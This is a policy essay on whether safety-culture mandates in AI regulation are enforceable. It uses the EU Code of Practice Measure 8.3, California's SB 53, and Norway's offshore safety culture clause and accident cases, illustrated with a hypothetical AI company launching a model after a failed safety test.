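# Safety culture requirements in AI regulation: whether tone-at-the-top mandates can be enforced

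## What safety culture is and what enforcing it would take

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, savings or a launch date. The idea comes from nuclear power, and regulators in aviation, offshore oil and finance have since used versions of it. In AI, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code of July 2025, undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture". A culture requirement is any provision, in a statute or a voluntary code, that calls for an organisation to have, promote or assess a safety culture.

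Such requirements are easy to write but harder to enforce, because a regulator that can fine a company for running a reactor without a backup pump has no obvious way to fine it for having the wrong attitude toward safety.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is running the last safety tests on a new model, two days before launch. The model should refuse requests for help making a toxic gas, and the company's own limit allows it to comply once in a hundred attempts. It complies four times. Under the written policy, she should inform the head of safety, and the launch should wait until someone fixes the problem. Nobody else has seen the result yet. The policy only partly determines whether she reports it and what her managers do if she does.

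### Chernobyl and the first definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) coined the term "safety culture". A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine had exploded on 26 April that year, and in August Soviet scientists gave the first published account of the accident at an IAEA review meeting in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote the report and relied heavily on the Soviet account, which blamed the operators for almost everything.

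Six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the group revised much of this account. It accepted that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule, and it put more weight on the reactor's design. When the emergency shutdown rods dropped from their highest position, they could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had found this fault in 1983. The chief engineering organisation then told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten".

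The second review still faulted the operators. When they could not bring the reactor back up to the 700 megawatts that their test plan required, they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at 200. But the group now also found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. It observed that many of the requirements of a safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations, but these were not enforced", so the accident that gave the field its vocabulary was partly a failure of enforcement. Safety engineers have since adopted the shift away from blaming operators as a general rule. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson to AI that operator error is a product of the environment, so reducing errors requires changing the environment.

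Most later definitions of safety culture derive from the one in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, which appeared between the two accident reports. It defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had widened the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, according to the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

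Under this wording, the right amount of attention depends on how significant the issue is, which somebody has to judge. The engineer's manager may sincerely believe that four slips in a hundred are trivial for a model that will sit behind other safeguards. He could then launch on time and argue that the failed test had received all the attention it deserved.

INSAG predicted that everyone in the industry would respond to its description of safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added long lists of questions about how an organisation behaves. It intended the questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist, which is reasonable for guidance but makes them an awkward starting point for a rule. The group's more lasting contribution was a working hypothesis that every attempt to regulate culture depends on. It held that attitudes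 are intangible but lead to "tangible manifestations", which an observer can use to test the underlying attitudes.

Safety culture still has no agreed definition. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, report more than 51 distinct definitions and repeat a complaint that the concept has "the definitional precision of a cloud".

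### Three layers, and which of them an inspector sees

The management scholar Edgar Schein gives the most useful account of what lies beneath an organisation's visible practices. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three layers by how visible they are to an observer. The most visible are artifacts, which are everything a visitor can see or hear, such as the test log, the launch checklist, the organisation chart and the way people behave in the launch meeting. Below them are espoused beliefs and values, which are what members say they care about, such as a policy that safety comes before deadlines. The deepest layer is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them and find it hard to imagine acting any other way. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of the culture. His earlier article in MIT Sloan Management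 Review, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, defines them as assumptions that a group arrived at while coping with its problems, found to work well enough, and teaches to newcomers as the correct way to see things.

That history explains why the engineer has half decided what to do before the test fails. A leader proposes something, the group tries it, and it seems to work. After enough repetitions, people forget that it was ever only a proposal. Schein's example is a manager who believes that advertising cures falling sales, but beliefs about when to launch a product can form the same way. Suppose two AI companies have identical written policies. Last spring, the chief executive of one held back a release for nine days over a smaller failure than this one, explained the delay to the whole staff and thanked the tester by name. The chief executive of the other looked at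 a similar result, asked whether it was really a blocker, and launched. Nobody noticed any harm, and the tester who had objected was left out of the next project.

The second decision also worked. Staff learn at least as much from a risky launch that happens to hurt nobody as they do from a careful delay, and each further launch like it reinforces the lesson.

At the first company, the engineer sends her result to the head of safety within the hour, and the launch slips by a week while colleagues find the cause. At the second, she reruns the test with slightly different prompts until it passes, or files a ticket for someone to look at after release. If she does report the result, her manager questions whether a limit of one in a hundred was ever realistic, and by evening the limit has risen to five in a hundred. This can happen even if she fears no one. Schein describes a subordinate who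 sees that his boss's plan will fail but stays quiet because he comes from a tradition in which one does not embarrass a superior. Speaking up does not occur to him, and the boss, who assumes that everybody puts solving the problem first, cannot understand afterwards why he stayed quiet.

The second company is invented, but its habits resemble those described in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares AI development with past disasters and lists "no bad news" cultures, relentless rush work and weak internal controls among the preconditions of disaster present across the information technology sector. It notes that some people at NASA and its contractors knew before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 that a seal could fail in the cold. It also describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities around a new subsystem on the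 737 MAX. This argument by analogy doesn't show how many AI companies fit the description, but it makes the engineer's silence hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

An inspector visiting both companies would find identical policies. Managers at both would say in interviews that safety comes first, and quite possibly believe it. The first company's files would show a failed test and a late launch, while the second's would show that it passed every test and met every date. An inspector who looked only at the two upper layers could easily prefer the wrong company.

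In Schein's view, a culture's artifacts are easy to observe and very hard to decipher. He notes that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples, which nobody could learn from their shape. Observers who guess at a group's assumptions tend to project their own, so one visitor sees an informal office as inefficient and another sees a formal one as unable to innovate. They can avoid this by living in the group for a long time or questioning insiders closely. Inspectors rarely have time to live in the group, and questioning insiders mostly yields stated values, which may be no more than aspirations.

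However, in a passage that nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes, Schein advises a way to reach the deeper level of culture, which is to look for places where an organisation's conduct conflicts with what it professes and then ask what drives the conduct. At the second company, that would mean comparing the policy with the history of the limit and asking why the limit moved from one to five just before a launch.

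### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say about safety priorities at a given moment, and researchers usually measure it with a survey. The term has a separate origin in industrial psychology. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* recounts that Zohar first defined it as a summary of employees' shared perceptions of their work environment. He was objecting, much as INSAG later did, to managers who blamed workers for poor safety. Later definitions added that safety climate describes a particular moment.

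Many writers, including Ellis and colleagues in their paper, use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, but the difference matters to a regulator. Schein classes climate as an artifact, which means that underlying assumptions produce it and that it can change while they stay the same. If the second company's chief executive gave a moving speech about safety on Monday, a survey on Tuesday would probably show an improvement. The engineer might well agree that she would report a safety problem, although she has not yet had to do it with two days to go. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey of hospital staff, acknowledges that its questionnaire takes a "snapshot" of what front-line workers perceive and that surveys cannot capture the rest of a culture, such as behaviour, values and competence.

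Climate still has some value as evidence, though survey results can't be treated as equivalent to the culture itself. If most of a company's testers think that management always gives way before a launch, they have probably seen something, and a regulator would want to know about it.

### Tone at the top

The term for the leaders' part in safety culture, "tone at the top", comes from accounting. The Treadway Commission (1987), a US commission that studied why companies publish fraudulent accounts, concluded that the tone set by top management mattered more to honest reporting than anything else, and that a lax tone made fraud more likely however impressive the written rules were. It recommended that every public company write and enforce a code of conduct as a "tangible embodiment of the tone at the top". In Schein's terms, this treats a stated value as proof of an assumption, and the second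 AI company could easily produce a stated value.

The commission's sponsoring organisations, known as COSO, later published a framework for internal control with a broader test, in which directors and managers set the tone "through their directives, actions, and behavior". Tone at the top in this sense covers what leaders say, fund, reward and decide. The IAEA's nuclear safety advisers took a similar view, writing that safety culture "flows down" from the actions of senior management and that bonuses should not depend on output alone. Their example of a manager showing commitment closely resembles the nine-day delay at the first company. The manager sits down with staff who are worried that safety work is holding up the restart of the plant, and explains why safety comes first.

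In the United States, auditors already have a professional duty to assess tone at the top. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of public companies, an auditor examining a company's financial controls "must evaluate the control environment". This includes judging management's operating style and the integrity and ethical values of top management. The standard treats such controls as important but indirect, and the auditor's conclusions about them can change which other controls are tested and how thoroughly. A poor tone is therefore a reason for closer scrutiny, which is a more modest consequence than making a bad culture an offence and probably easier to defend.

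### Four tests of enforceability

Norway took a more direct approach in 2002, when its offshore petroleum regulations began requiring companies to encourage a sound health, safety and environment culture. The requirement proved highly controversial. *Regulating the Intangible. Searching for Safety Culture in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry*, a study based on interviews with 21 people from the regulator and the industry, describes the objections. They concern how a regulator can audit safety culture if nobody can specify what it means, how companies can know whether they comply, how anyone can punish a company for not having the right culture, and whether a regulator can influence culture at all. Any culture requirement can be tested against these four questions.

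1. Can the company tell what it must do? An instruction to promote a healthy risk culture gives the engineer's managers nothing in particular to do on the Tuesday before a Thursday launch. A rule against launching with a failed safety test unless a named executive has signed for it does.

2. Can an outsider find evidence of a breach? The evidence has to separate the two AI companies even though the worse one keeps the tidier files. It also has to exist in the first place, and an engineer who never mentions her result may leave none.

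3. Can the regulator impose a sanction that survives a challenge? A company facing a fine will ask which act, on which day, broke which duty. An inspector's impression that people seemed reluctant to speak may be perfectly accurate and still lose on appeal.

4. Does behaviour change as a result? This test pulls against the other three. The more exactly a rule names the required act, the easier it is to know, prove and punish a breach, and the easier it also becomes to perform the act and change nothing else. The second company could have its executive sign for every failed test without reading the results, or choose tests that the model is sure to pass. The IAEA's advisers warned in 1991 that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. To find out whether that has happened, a regulator would have to come back after several more launches and look at what engineers did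 with their bad results.

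## What AI rules ask of company culture

The clearest request for a good culture in any AI rule is Measure 8.3, which takes up less than a page in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The chapter applies only to companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The engineer's toxic-gas test belongs to the first group.

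### Measure 8.3, clause by clause

Measure 8.3 begins by committing signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way.

The first duty, to promote a healthy culture, requires only effort, so a company can fulfil it and still end up with an unhealthy one. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", "near miss" and "including", but not "promote", "healthy" or "culture". The duty to "ensure" is stronger, but it covers only people to whom the company has assigned responsibility for systemic risk. That probably includes the engineer but not a sales director who keeps asking when the model will ship. The engineer's manager is covered, but could argue that raising the limit from one in a hundred to five in a hundred was balanced.

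The drafters then list seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. The first is tone from the top, which they illustrate with leaders clearly communicating the company's Framework to staff. The Framework is the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk. This is much narrower than the accountants' test of tone, which also covers what managers do. The chief executive of the second company could satisfy it with a slide presentation and still let the launch go ahead a few days later.

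The next indicator is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". This is a low bar, because employees may stay quiet even when nobody forbids them to object, as the engineer at the second company does.

The indicator on incentives has more substance. It covers whether a company's incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and whether its risk staff are independent enough to assess a model without bias. An outsider could check some of this in company documents, such as who writes the head of safety's appraisal and whether her bonus depends on launch dates. The Code does not define how much independence is "sufficient".

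Another indicator is that staff report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework. This is an odd thing to ask of a company, because one that chooses to run an honest survey can't control the results. The text sets no survey frequency or pass mark, and it lets the company write the questions.

Staff should also actively use internal reporting channels, and the company should act "appropriately" on what they report. This expectation comes closest to addressing the engineer's silence, since a channel that nobody uses would count against the second company. But a year with few or no reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have been afraid to report or little may have gone wrong.

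The last two indicators concern whistleblowers. Under the first, a company should tell workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and make the policy easy to find. This is the only indicator with a fixed interval. An inspector could verify it in ten minutes but would learn almost nothing about the culture. Under the second, the company should not retaliate against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. This indicator is specific about retaliation, naming dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile workplace. However, it doesn't obviously cover objections that stay inside the company, such as the one the tester raised with the chief executive before the second company left them out of its next project.

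### Examples, minimums and safe harbours

None of the seven indicators is compulsory. They are listed as examples and joined with "and/or", so a signatory could rely on a few of them or point instead to other signs of a healthy culture.

The wording of the culture indicators may well be deliberate. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that counts as "the minimum required", and its definitions also cover other forms of a defined word. The drafters used such forms in Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for systemic risk, and in Measure 8.2, on resources, but they did not use the word in any form for the culture indicators.

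Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility into four jobs: overseeing the company's risk management, owning and managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate. The company spreads these jobs across its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors it has.

The Measure then offers a safe harbour, which is a set of steps that the Code presumes to be enough. A company qualifies if, as appropriate for its risks, it takes all of them:

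- It gives oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- It makes executives who run research or product development responsible for the risks that their work creates.
- It assigns support and monitoring to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who "must not also be responsible" for the core business.
- It has a head of internal audit, or someone similar, provide assurance, with an audit function behind them.

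Smaller companies get lighter versions. Measure 8.2 adds that management bodies will oversee the resources these people receive, including staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team can't properly rerun a failed test without time on the company's chips.

An inspector could check most of this against an organisation chart and a budget. A large company that makes its head of product its only chief risk officer, for example, clearly falls outside the presumption. Measure 8.3, by contrast, gives the engineer's managers no list of steps they must complete, and none that would protect them if they did.

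Because there is no safe harbour, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, has some discretion. One of the Code's recitals calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". The Office could therefore tell a company that had worked through all seven indicators that its culture still did not serve that purpose. The company would reply, with some justification, that it had done everything the text suggests.

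Even careful readers treat the text's examples as duties, which a company's lawyers would not do. In their guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen write that signatories are "required" to allow open challenge of risk decisions and to keep risk staff independent, and that they "commit" to the annual notice and to non-retaliation. The guide is still a sensible forecast of what the AI Office will ask about, because a company that could show none of these things would have trouble explaining how it promotes a healthy culture.

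The Code is more useful on evidence than on the standard itself. Under Measure 10.1, signatories track the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so they can show them to the AI Office on request. Raising the engineer's limit from one to five is arguably a key decision, and a dated record would show that it came two days before a launch. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their Framework, and give reasons where they haven't. Neither duty would reveal a failed test that the engineer never reported.

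### How the wording changed between drafts

The duty to promote a healthy risk culture started out weaker. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), signatories "commit" to allocating responsibility for systemic risk but are only "encouraged" to promote a healthy risk culture. An explanatory note lists the culture language among the voluntary measures the drafters added after suggestions from stakeholders.

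That draft also set performance indicators as targets for showing compliance. The indicators for this commitment covered matters such as a chief risk officer, a risk or audit committee and internal audit, and none of them measured culture. One incentive the draft recommended, "rewards for cautious behaviour and internal flagging of risks", is missing from the final Code. An inspector could have checked for it by asking what happened to the pay and prospects of the last few people who delayed a launch.

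The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) no longer included the performance indicators and warned readers not to expect them back. It also adopted the principle that measures should be specific, so that providers "should have a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". The final text of Measure 8.3 is less specific than this principle requires.

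The third draft of the Code seems to have been firmer on retaliation than the final version. METR's sample company framework, published in April 2025, followed that draft. It made five promises about culture and, in a separate section, promised not to retaliate against workers who inform regulators. In the final Code, non-retaliation is the last of seven examples. The drafters therefore turned the general duty to promote a culture from an encouragement into a commitment, but apparently turned non-retaliation, one of the most checkable parts of that duty, from a commitment into an example. They may have felt able to do this because EU whistleblower law applies anyway, as one of the Code's recitals confirms.

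### What a signature commits a company to

The Code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which gives it its legal force. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not mention culture. The Code presents all of Commitment 8, including the part on culture, as a way of meeting Article 55(1). Article 56 provides for codes of practice and for an assessment of whether each one is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit, have judged this Code adequate.

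The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the final text that the Code "does not impose obligations". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act itself, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. To fine a company over its culture, the Commission would therefore have to show that the culture was poor, that this caused the company to assess or mitigate systemic risk inadequately, and that this failure broke Article 55. The link between the culture and the failure would be the hardest part to prove, and the Commission would have little reason to raise culture if it could prove inadequate testing directly.

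Under the Code's statement of objectives, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A company could match all seven indicators in Measure 8.3 and still break the law. At least in principle, it could also comply with the Act by some other route without following any of them.

Signatories gain an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement for them on whether they adhere to the Code. They may also withdraw at any time, so a company that objected to a finding about its culture could leave, although it would then have to justify its whole approach to systemic risk from scratch.

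Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the culture measure, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the lawyer Corinne Khayat.

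A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that it may send such companies more requests for information. Measure 8.3 can therefore affect Meta indirectly, because Meta might have to explain how its own measures compare with it.

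### What companies promise in their own frameworks

A signatory can probably write a complete Framework without discussing culture. Measure 1.1 calls for a description of how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk and a high-level description of how it assesses and mitigates that risk. METR reads the second description as covering Commitments 2 to 6, and culture comes under Commitment 8. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

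Three of the largest signatories had published frameworks before the final Code appeared, which shows what they were willing to promise without it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went furthest. It gave staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy to a designated officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people raising safety concerns. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had "adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments", a promise that METR quotes in its later sample framework.

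OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let any employee use a separate company policy to raise concerns about violations, and the company promised to track and investigate those concerns. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named internal councils that would approve a response once a model came close to a dangerous capability, but it included no similar process for staff who disagreed with the councils.

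Outsiders could check some of these promises, such as whether Anthropic's contracts contain the forbidden clause and whether the outside review took place. OpenAI's promise to investigate is harder to check without seeing the company's record of concerns. In their frameworks, none of the three companies promised to survey staff about safety or to reward anyone for caution, which are the matters where culture would show most.

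METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might write these promises if it treated the Code's examples as duties. METR does not offer the document as its own recommendation. The document's imaginary developer promotes a balanced approach to risk "by doing all of the following" and lists eleven items. The table compares the main ones with the Code's examples.

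| Example in Measure 8.3 | Promise in METR's sample |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone | Leaders set "the right tone", for instance by clearly presenting the framework |
| The company allows challenge of risk decisions | The company enables it |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Nearly the same words |
| Surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | Regular anonymous surveys, with the same finding |
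| Staff use reporting channels and the company acts on reports | Anonymous channels, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly sharing of all reports with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses |
| The company tells workers yearly about its whistleblower policy | The same, plus publication online and a check that staff have acknowledged it |
| No retaliation against people who inform the authorities | The same, plus no contracts that stop staff from disclosing concerns about systemic risk |

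METR made the items on reporting and whistleblowing much more exact. It left the items on tone, challenge and incentives almost unchanged, although it was free to rewrite them. This suggests that nobody has yet found a short sentence that would make a leader's tone checkable, and that political compromise among the Code's drafters only partly explains why these items are vague.

A company that adopted the survey item's wording would be promising both to survey its staff and to find them comfortable. If staff honestly said they were not, the company would break its own framework, which gives it a strong reason to ask questions that are unlikely to draw bad answers.

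### California, New York and Congress

METR also wrote its sample to satisfy California's SB 53, which is the source of much of the sample's extra precision. The law applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not require a healthy culture, but each of these large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices it will use to make sure its processes are carried out. Each must also give staff a reasonable way to report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

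SB 53 differs most from the Code in how it treats the published framework. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer's commitments in the framework are legally binding and that the state can seek up to $1 million for each failure to keep them. Suppose the second company publishes a rule that no model launches with a failed safety test unless a named executive has approved it, and then launches one without approval. California would have to prove only that the company broke its own rule, not anything about attitudes. According to METR's notes on the statute, a developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework. That could matter to a company whose habits no longer match its stated values.

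In this way, a culture promise that a company writes for EU regulators could become enforceable in California if it appears in the framework the company publishes there. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing the draft would prefer "we encourage openness" to "we survey all staff every March and give the board the results", because only the second can be broken. The law sets the topics the framework must cover but leaves companies considerable freedom over how specific to make their commitments.

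New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. Neither law requires companies to have a good culture. More detailed frameworks could still help if they leave less room for commitments too vague to break.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the three main proposals on frontier AI pending in Congress early that month. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act,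 still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

These bills mainly regulate models and their release, and a healthy culture is not a central requirement. Liability might still change how the second company's managers feel about a failed test, since a launch that went wrong would cost them money regardless of their policy. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a company's published promises would still bind it in California whichever bill passed.

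## Wording the requirement: what other regulators have tried

Other regulators had addressed safety culture before Measure 8.3 was drafted. Norway requires its offshore oil companies to encourage a sound safety culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead issued a non-binding policy statement. International standards for nuclear power and aviation require companies to run a management system and make culture one of its purposes, while Canada and California require certain companies to assess their own culture every few years. The engineer's employer would have different things to do under each of these wordings, and an inspector would look for a different kind of breach.

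### Norway's duty to have a sound culture

*Culture and Control* (Kringen, 2008), a doctoral thesis based partly on fieldwork inside the offshore regulator, traced the Norwegian clause to the first manager of a project to rewrite the offshore rules, an official who had stopped trusting formal systems. The manager had studied the Chernobyl investigation, American aviation accident reports and research on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. All of them seemed to show that a company could have competent people, sturdy equipment and thorough procedures and still do something reckless. Norwegian oil companies looked similarly vulnerable, since they had "loads of rules and procedures that no one comply with".

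The drafters considered mentioning culture in the preface or the purpose clause, but decided that either would be too weak and gave it its own section. From 2002, the company responsible had to "encourage and promote" a sound health, safety and environment culture, meant to help "everyone" in the industry take on responsibility. The official guideline explained why culture mattered and how widely the clause applied, but barely described a sound culture. Most of the people who could have explained it had left the regulator by then. The regulator's director general later told Kringen that the clause was "more policy than anything else". The idea was to start a process and work out its content with the industry.

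That may be a good way to open a conversation, but a company with a legal duty wants to know when it has done enough. In *Regulating the Intangible. Searching for Safety Culture in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry*, Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov describe how companies turned to consultants for surveys and behaviour programmes aimed at front-line workers, which included personal safety contracts and T-shirts that read "I am responsible for safety here". The regulator had wanted companies to examine how management, organisation and working relationships affected safety. One member of its staff had expected the clause to become "food for the consultants" and felt that it had.

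The word "everyone" made the misreading easy, and the consultants already had behaviour programmes to sell. A programme for drill crews may also have suited senior managers, because it left their own decisions alone. The second AI company could similarly send every tester on a course about owning safety while its chief executive kept asking, two days before each launch, whether a failed test was really a blocker.

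The regulator, now called Havtil, responded by changing the text. Section 15 of its Framework Regulations no longer contains the word "everyone". Companies must instead encourage a sound culture through "continuous work to reduce risk" and to improve health, safety and the environment. The T-shirts are harder to defend under this wording, but companies can learn little from it about what would be a better answer, since an oil company that takes its other legal duties seriously is already working continuously to reduce risk.

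### Two fatal accidents in the first year

The regulator had an early chance to test whether it could prove a breach. On 17 April 2002, a 191-kilogram piece of pipe fell about 13 metres through an opening in the drill deck of the rig Byford Dolphin and killed an engineer working below. According to Kringen, the investigators found missing work permits, an opening that nobody had covered properly, and a radio warning that the people below never heard because they were tuned to another frequency. Several people had seen rules being broken and not stepped in. Supervisors had known of similar breaches before and tacitly accepted them.

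The investigators concluded from this that the rig had a bad safety culture, and recorded that as a separate breach. In its report to the police, the regulator conceded that neither the clause nor the guideline gave any criteria for judging a culture, but maintained that this one fell short. The public prosecutor fined the rig company 1.2 million kroner, citing the culture clause among many other provisions. Statoil, which was responsible for the operation, received a second fine of 1 million kroner that did not mention culture. Kringen concluded that the clause had added nothing in law, because the same evidence also showed that the company had neglected its ordinary duties to follow the rules and supervise its own work. Citing culture served mainly to stress how serious the case was.

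The other accident happened that November on Gyda, a platform run by British Petroleum (BP), where a deckhand was crushed between two containers during a lifting operation. The investigators counted 18 breaches. The regulator had audited the same kind of operation there a few months earlier and pointed out several flaws directly relevant to the accident. BP had corrected none of them. The report again found a poor culture, citing widespread breaches that people had collectively accepted.

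BP objected strongly, arguing that one lifting operation was too little evidence to judge its culture. Gyda was its model platform and had gone two or three years without an accident. The regulator replied that it had spoken only of indications. The eventual fine of 3 million kroner was based on the specific breaches and BP's duty to supervise its contractors, not on the culture clause. BP, the company that took the diagnosis most seriously, meanwhile started campaigns on personal accountability, including one to make people use the handrail on stairs. These campaigns had much the same focus on individual behaviour that the regulator had been trying to discourage.

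An official who had worked on the Gyda case thought collective rule-breaking might be a fair sign of a deficient culture, but also asked how a regulator that ordered a company to repair its culture would decide "when is it good enough?" A company ordered to cover an opening in a deck can send a photograph of the cover, but nobody could say what BP should send to show that it had repaired its culture.

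The ministry's lawyers had suggested that the clause might apply where a company "deliberately and continuously neglected" rules and procedures. This is probably the closest anyone came to a usable definition of a breach, and the second AI company's conduct might well fit it. Several people there know that testers rerun failed tests until they pass and that managers accept this, but nobody steps in. However, an inspector who could prove this could also prove that the company had broken its own testing policy, which would be a much easier case to make.

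### What the regulator does instead

The regulator was reluctant to use the clause. Early on, one of its directors had references to culture removed from several audit reports before they went out. A small team drafted a guide to auditing culture but dropped it after deciding that it looked much like the guides auditors already had. By the time Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov did their interviews, the regulator had a policy of not basing orders on the clause. One engineer there told them that he or she could defend the clause "from here to eternity" but hoped never to use it as the legal basis for a decision. Another staff member had just heard that an investigation team had considered issuing an order under the clause, and thought this was a good sign even though the team decided against it.

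The regulations do not require this restraint. The culture clause is in a chapter of basic principles, which under Section 9 "shall also serve as the basis for the authorities' enforcement". A Norwegian oil company therefore has a binding duty that its regulator has chosen not to enforce directly, though a future regulator could decide to do so.

Recent orders suggest that the policy has lasted. In January 2026 the regulator, Havtil, issued an order to Macro Offshore after an audit of its accommodation unit Haven. The trade magazine Offshore reported that the audit had found weak governing documents, inadequate analyses, limited employee participation and only partial follow-up of earlier findings, which many people would call a culture problem. Havtil told the company to map its working environment risks, correct what it found and show how safety delegates took part, but it cited rules on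 analysing the working environment, handling non-conformities and employee participation. It relied on rules about planning and non-conformities when it set deadlines for Island Offshore and Noble Drilling. A few orders can't prove that Havtil has never used the culture clause, but they show how it enforces other rules instead.

The most interesting of these is Havtil's 2025 order to the drilling company COSL. It required the company to make sure by 30 June that its procedures were used in a way that fulfilled their purpose, and to measure by 19 September whether the action had worked. The legal basis was an ordinary rule about procedures. The official who proposed the culture clause had been worried about people ignoring procedures, and here the regulator dealt with that problem through a duty that a company can understand and an inspector can check. After auditing another COSL rig two years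 earlier, Havtil (2023) had listed 16 non-conformities, including one on the psychosocial working environment, and attributed them individually and collectively to inadequate management.

### Should regulators stay away from culture?

In the title of a 2013 book chapter, Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt advised regulators to "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead". Much of the case for their advice comes from Norway. The companies couldn't tell what the clause required, so they bought what was on offer. The inspectors could describe a bad culture only by listing breaches of other rules, and those breaches were enough to justify a fine. Arguments over the word also took up time. A regulator's contact person for BP regretted the energy that went into the dispute over Gyda, and Kringen later warned that talk of culture could distract people from more tangible safety problems.

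Regulators can stick to rules without giving up on culture. A company's underlying assumptions show in how it writes its rules, whether people follow them, and what happens when a rule turns out to be unworkable. For example, if an inspector asked the second AI company why it raised its limit, an honest answer would describe the company's culture.

Antonsen and colleagues defend the clause. They interviewed eight people at the regulator about how the clause came about, and 13 people at three oil companies about how the companies had developed their safety programmes over the previous decade. They found that the clause had given inspectors a legal basis for asking top managers what information they used to judge how safety was really going, instead of asking engineers about valves and maintenance. According to one of the regulator's staff, the managers couldn't answer and fell back on monthly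 accident statistics.

That question would work just as well on the chief executive of an AI company. At the second company, he would answer with a report showing that every model had passed every test, and an inspector who had seen the history of the limit could ask how he knew the report was true. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, also makes it hard for a top manager to pass the question down, because its guidelines explain that managers keep their overall responsibility when they delegate tasks.

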